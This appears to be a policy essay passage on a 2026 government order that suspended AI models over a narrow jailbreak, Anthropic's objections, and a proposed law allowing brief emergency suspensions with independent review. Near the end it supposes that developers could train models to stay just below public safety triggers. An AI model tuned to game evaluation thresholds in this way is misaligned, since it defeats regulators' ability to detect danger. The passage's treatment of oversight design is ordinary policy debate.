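In its complaint about June, Anthropic argued that suspending every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks. Every developer would then meet the condition for punishment, so officials could choose whom to punish.

The same administration had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and in August a judge found that the blacklisting had violated the company's constitutional rights. That makes the worry about abuse reasonable, but it doesn't show that the June order was retaliation. Amazon's warning was real, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

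A bad relationship can weaken even a justified threat. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that both sides in a sanctions dispute consider future conflicts. Drezner (2003) explains that if both expect many more conflicts, each fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. A developer that expects another fight with the White House may therefore refuse a demand it would have accepted from officials it trusted. Researchers may also become more reluctant to report a jailbreak if they think the report could shut down the whole product.

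Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet those principles. When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. The experts' open letter also asked for an open and scientific process. Anthropic has an interest in a formal process, since it would make a sudden order harder to issue. But its position is consistent with what it said in February, because a law that binds its rivals would remove much of its reason for not pausing alone.

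The government can reply that a slow process is useless in an emergency, and that it sometimes can't reveal how it learned of a threat. Detailed public triggers would also tell attackers what officials look for and encourage developers to train their models to stay just below them. Anthropic found its own thresholds too ambiguous for clear answers, so it can't reasonably expect Congress to write perfect ones.

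A law could allow for both concerns by letting officials suspend a model immediately for a few days, as long as they gave the developer their reasons and as much of the evidence as possible. Government testers would use that time to check whether other available models could do the same thing, and the order would lapse unless an independent reviewer extended it. In June this might have ended the dispute within a week, or given the public a better reason for the suspension. The reviewer would need access to secret evidence and enough independence to reject it, which is hard to guarantee when officials invoke national security. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, but it could not stop anyone from running a Chinese model they had already downloaded.
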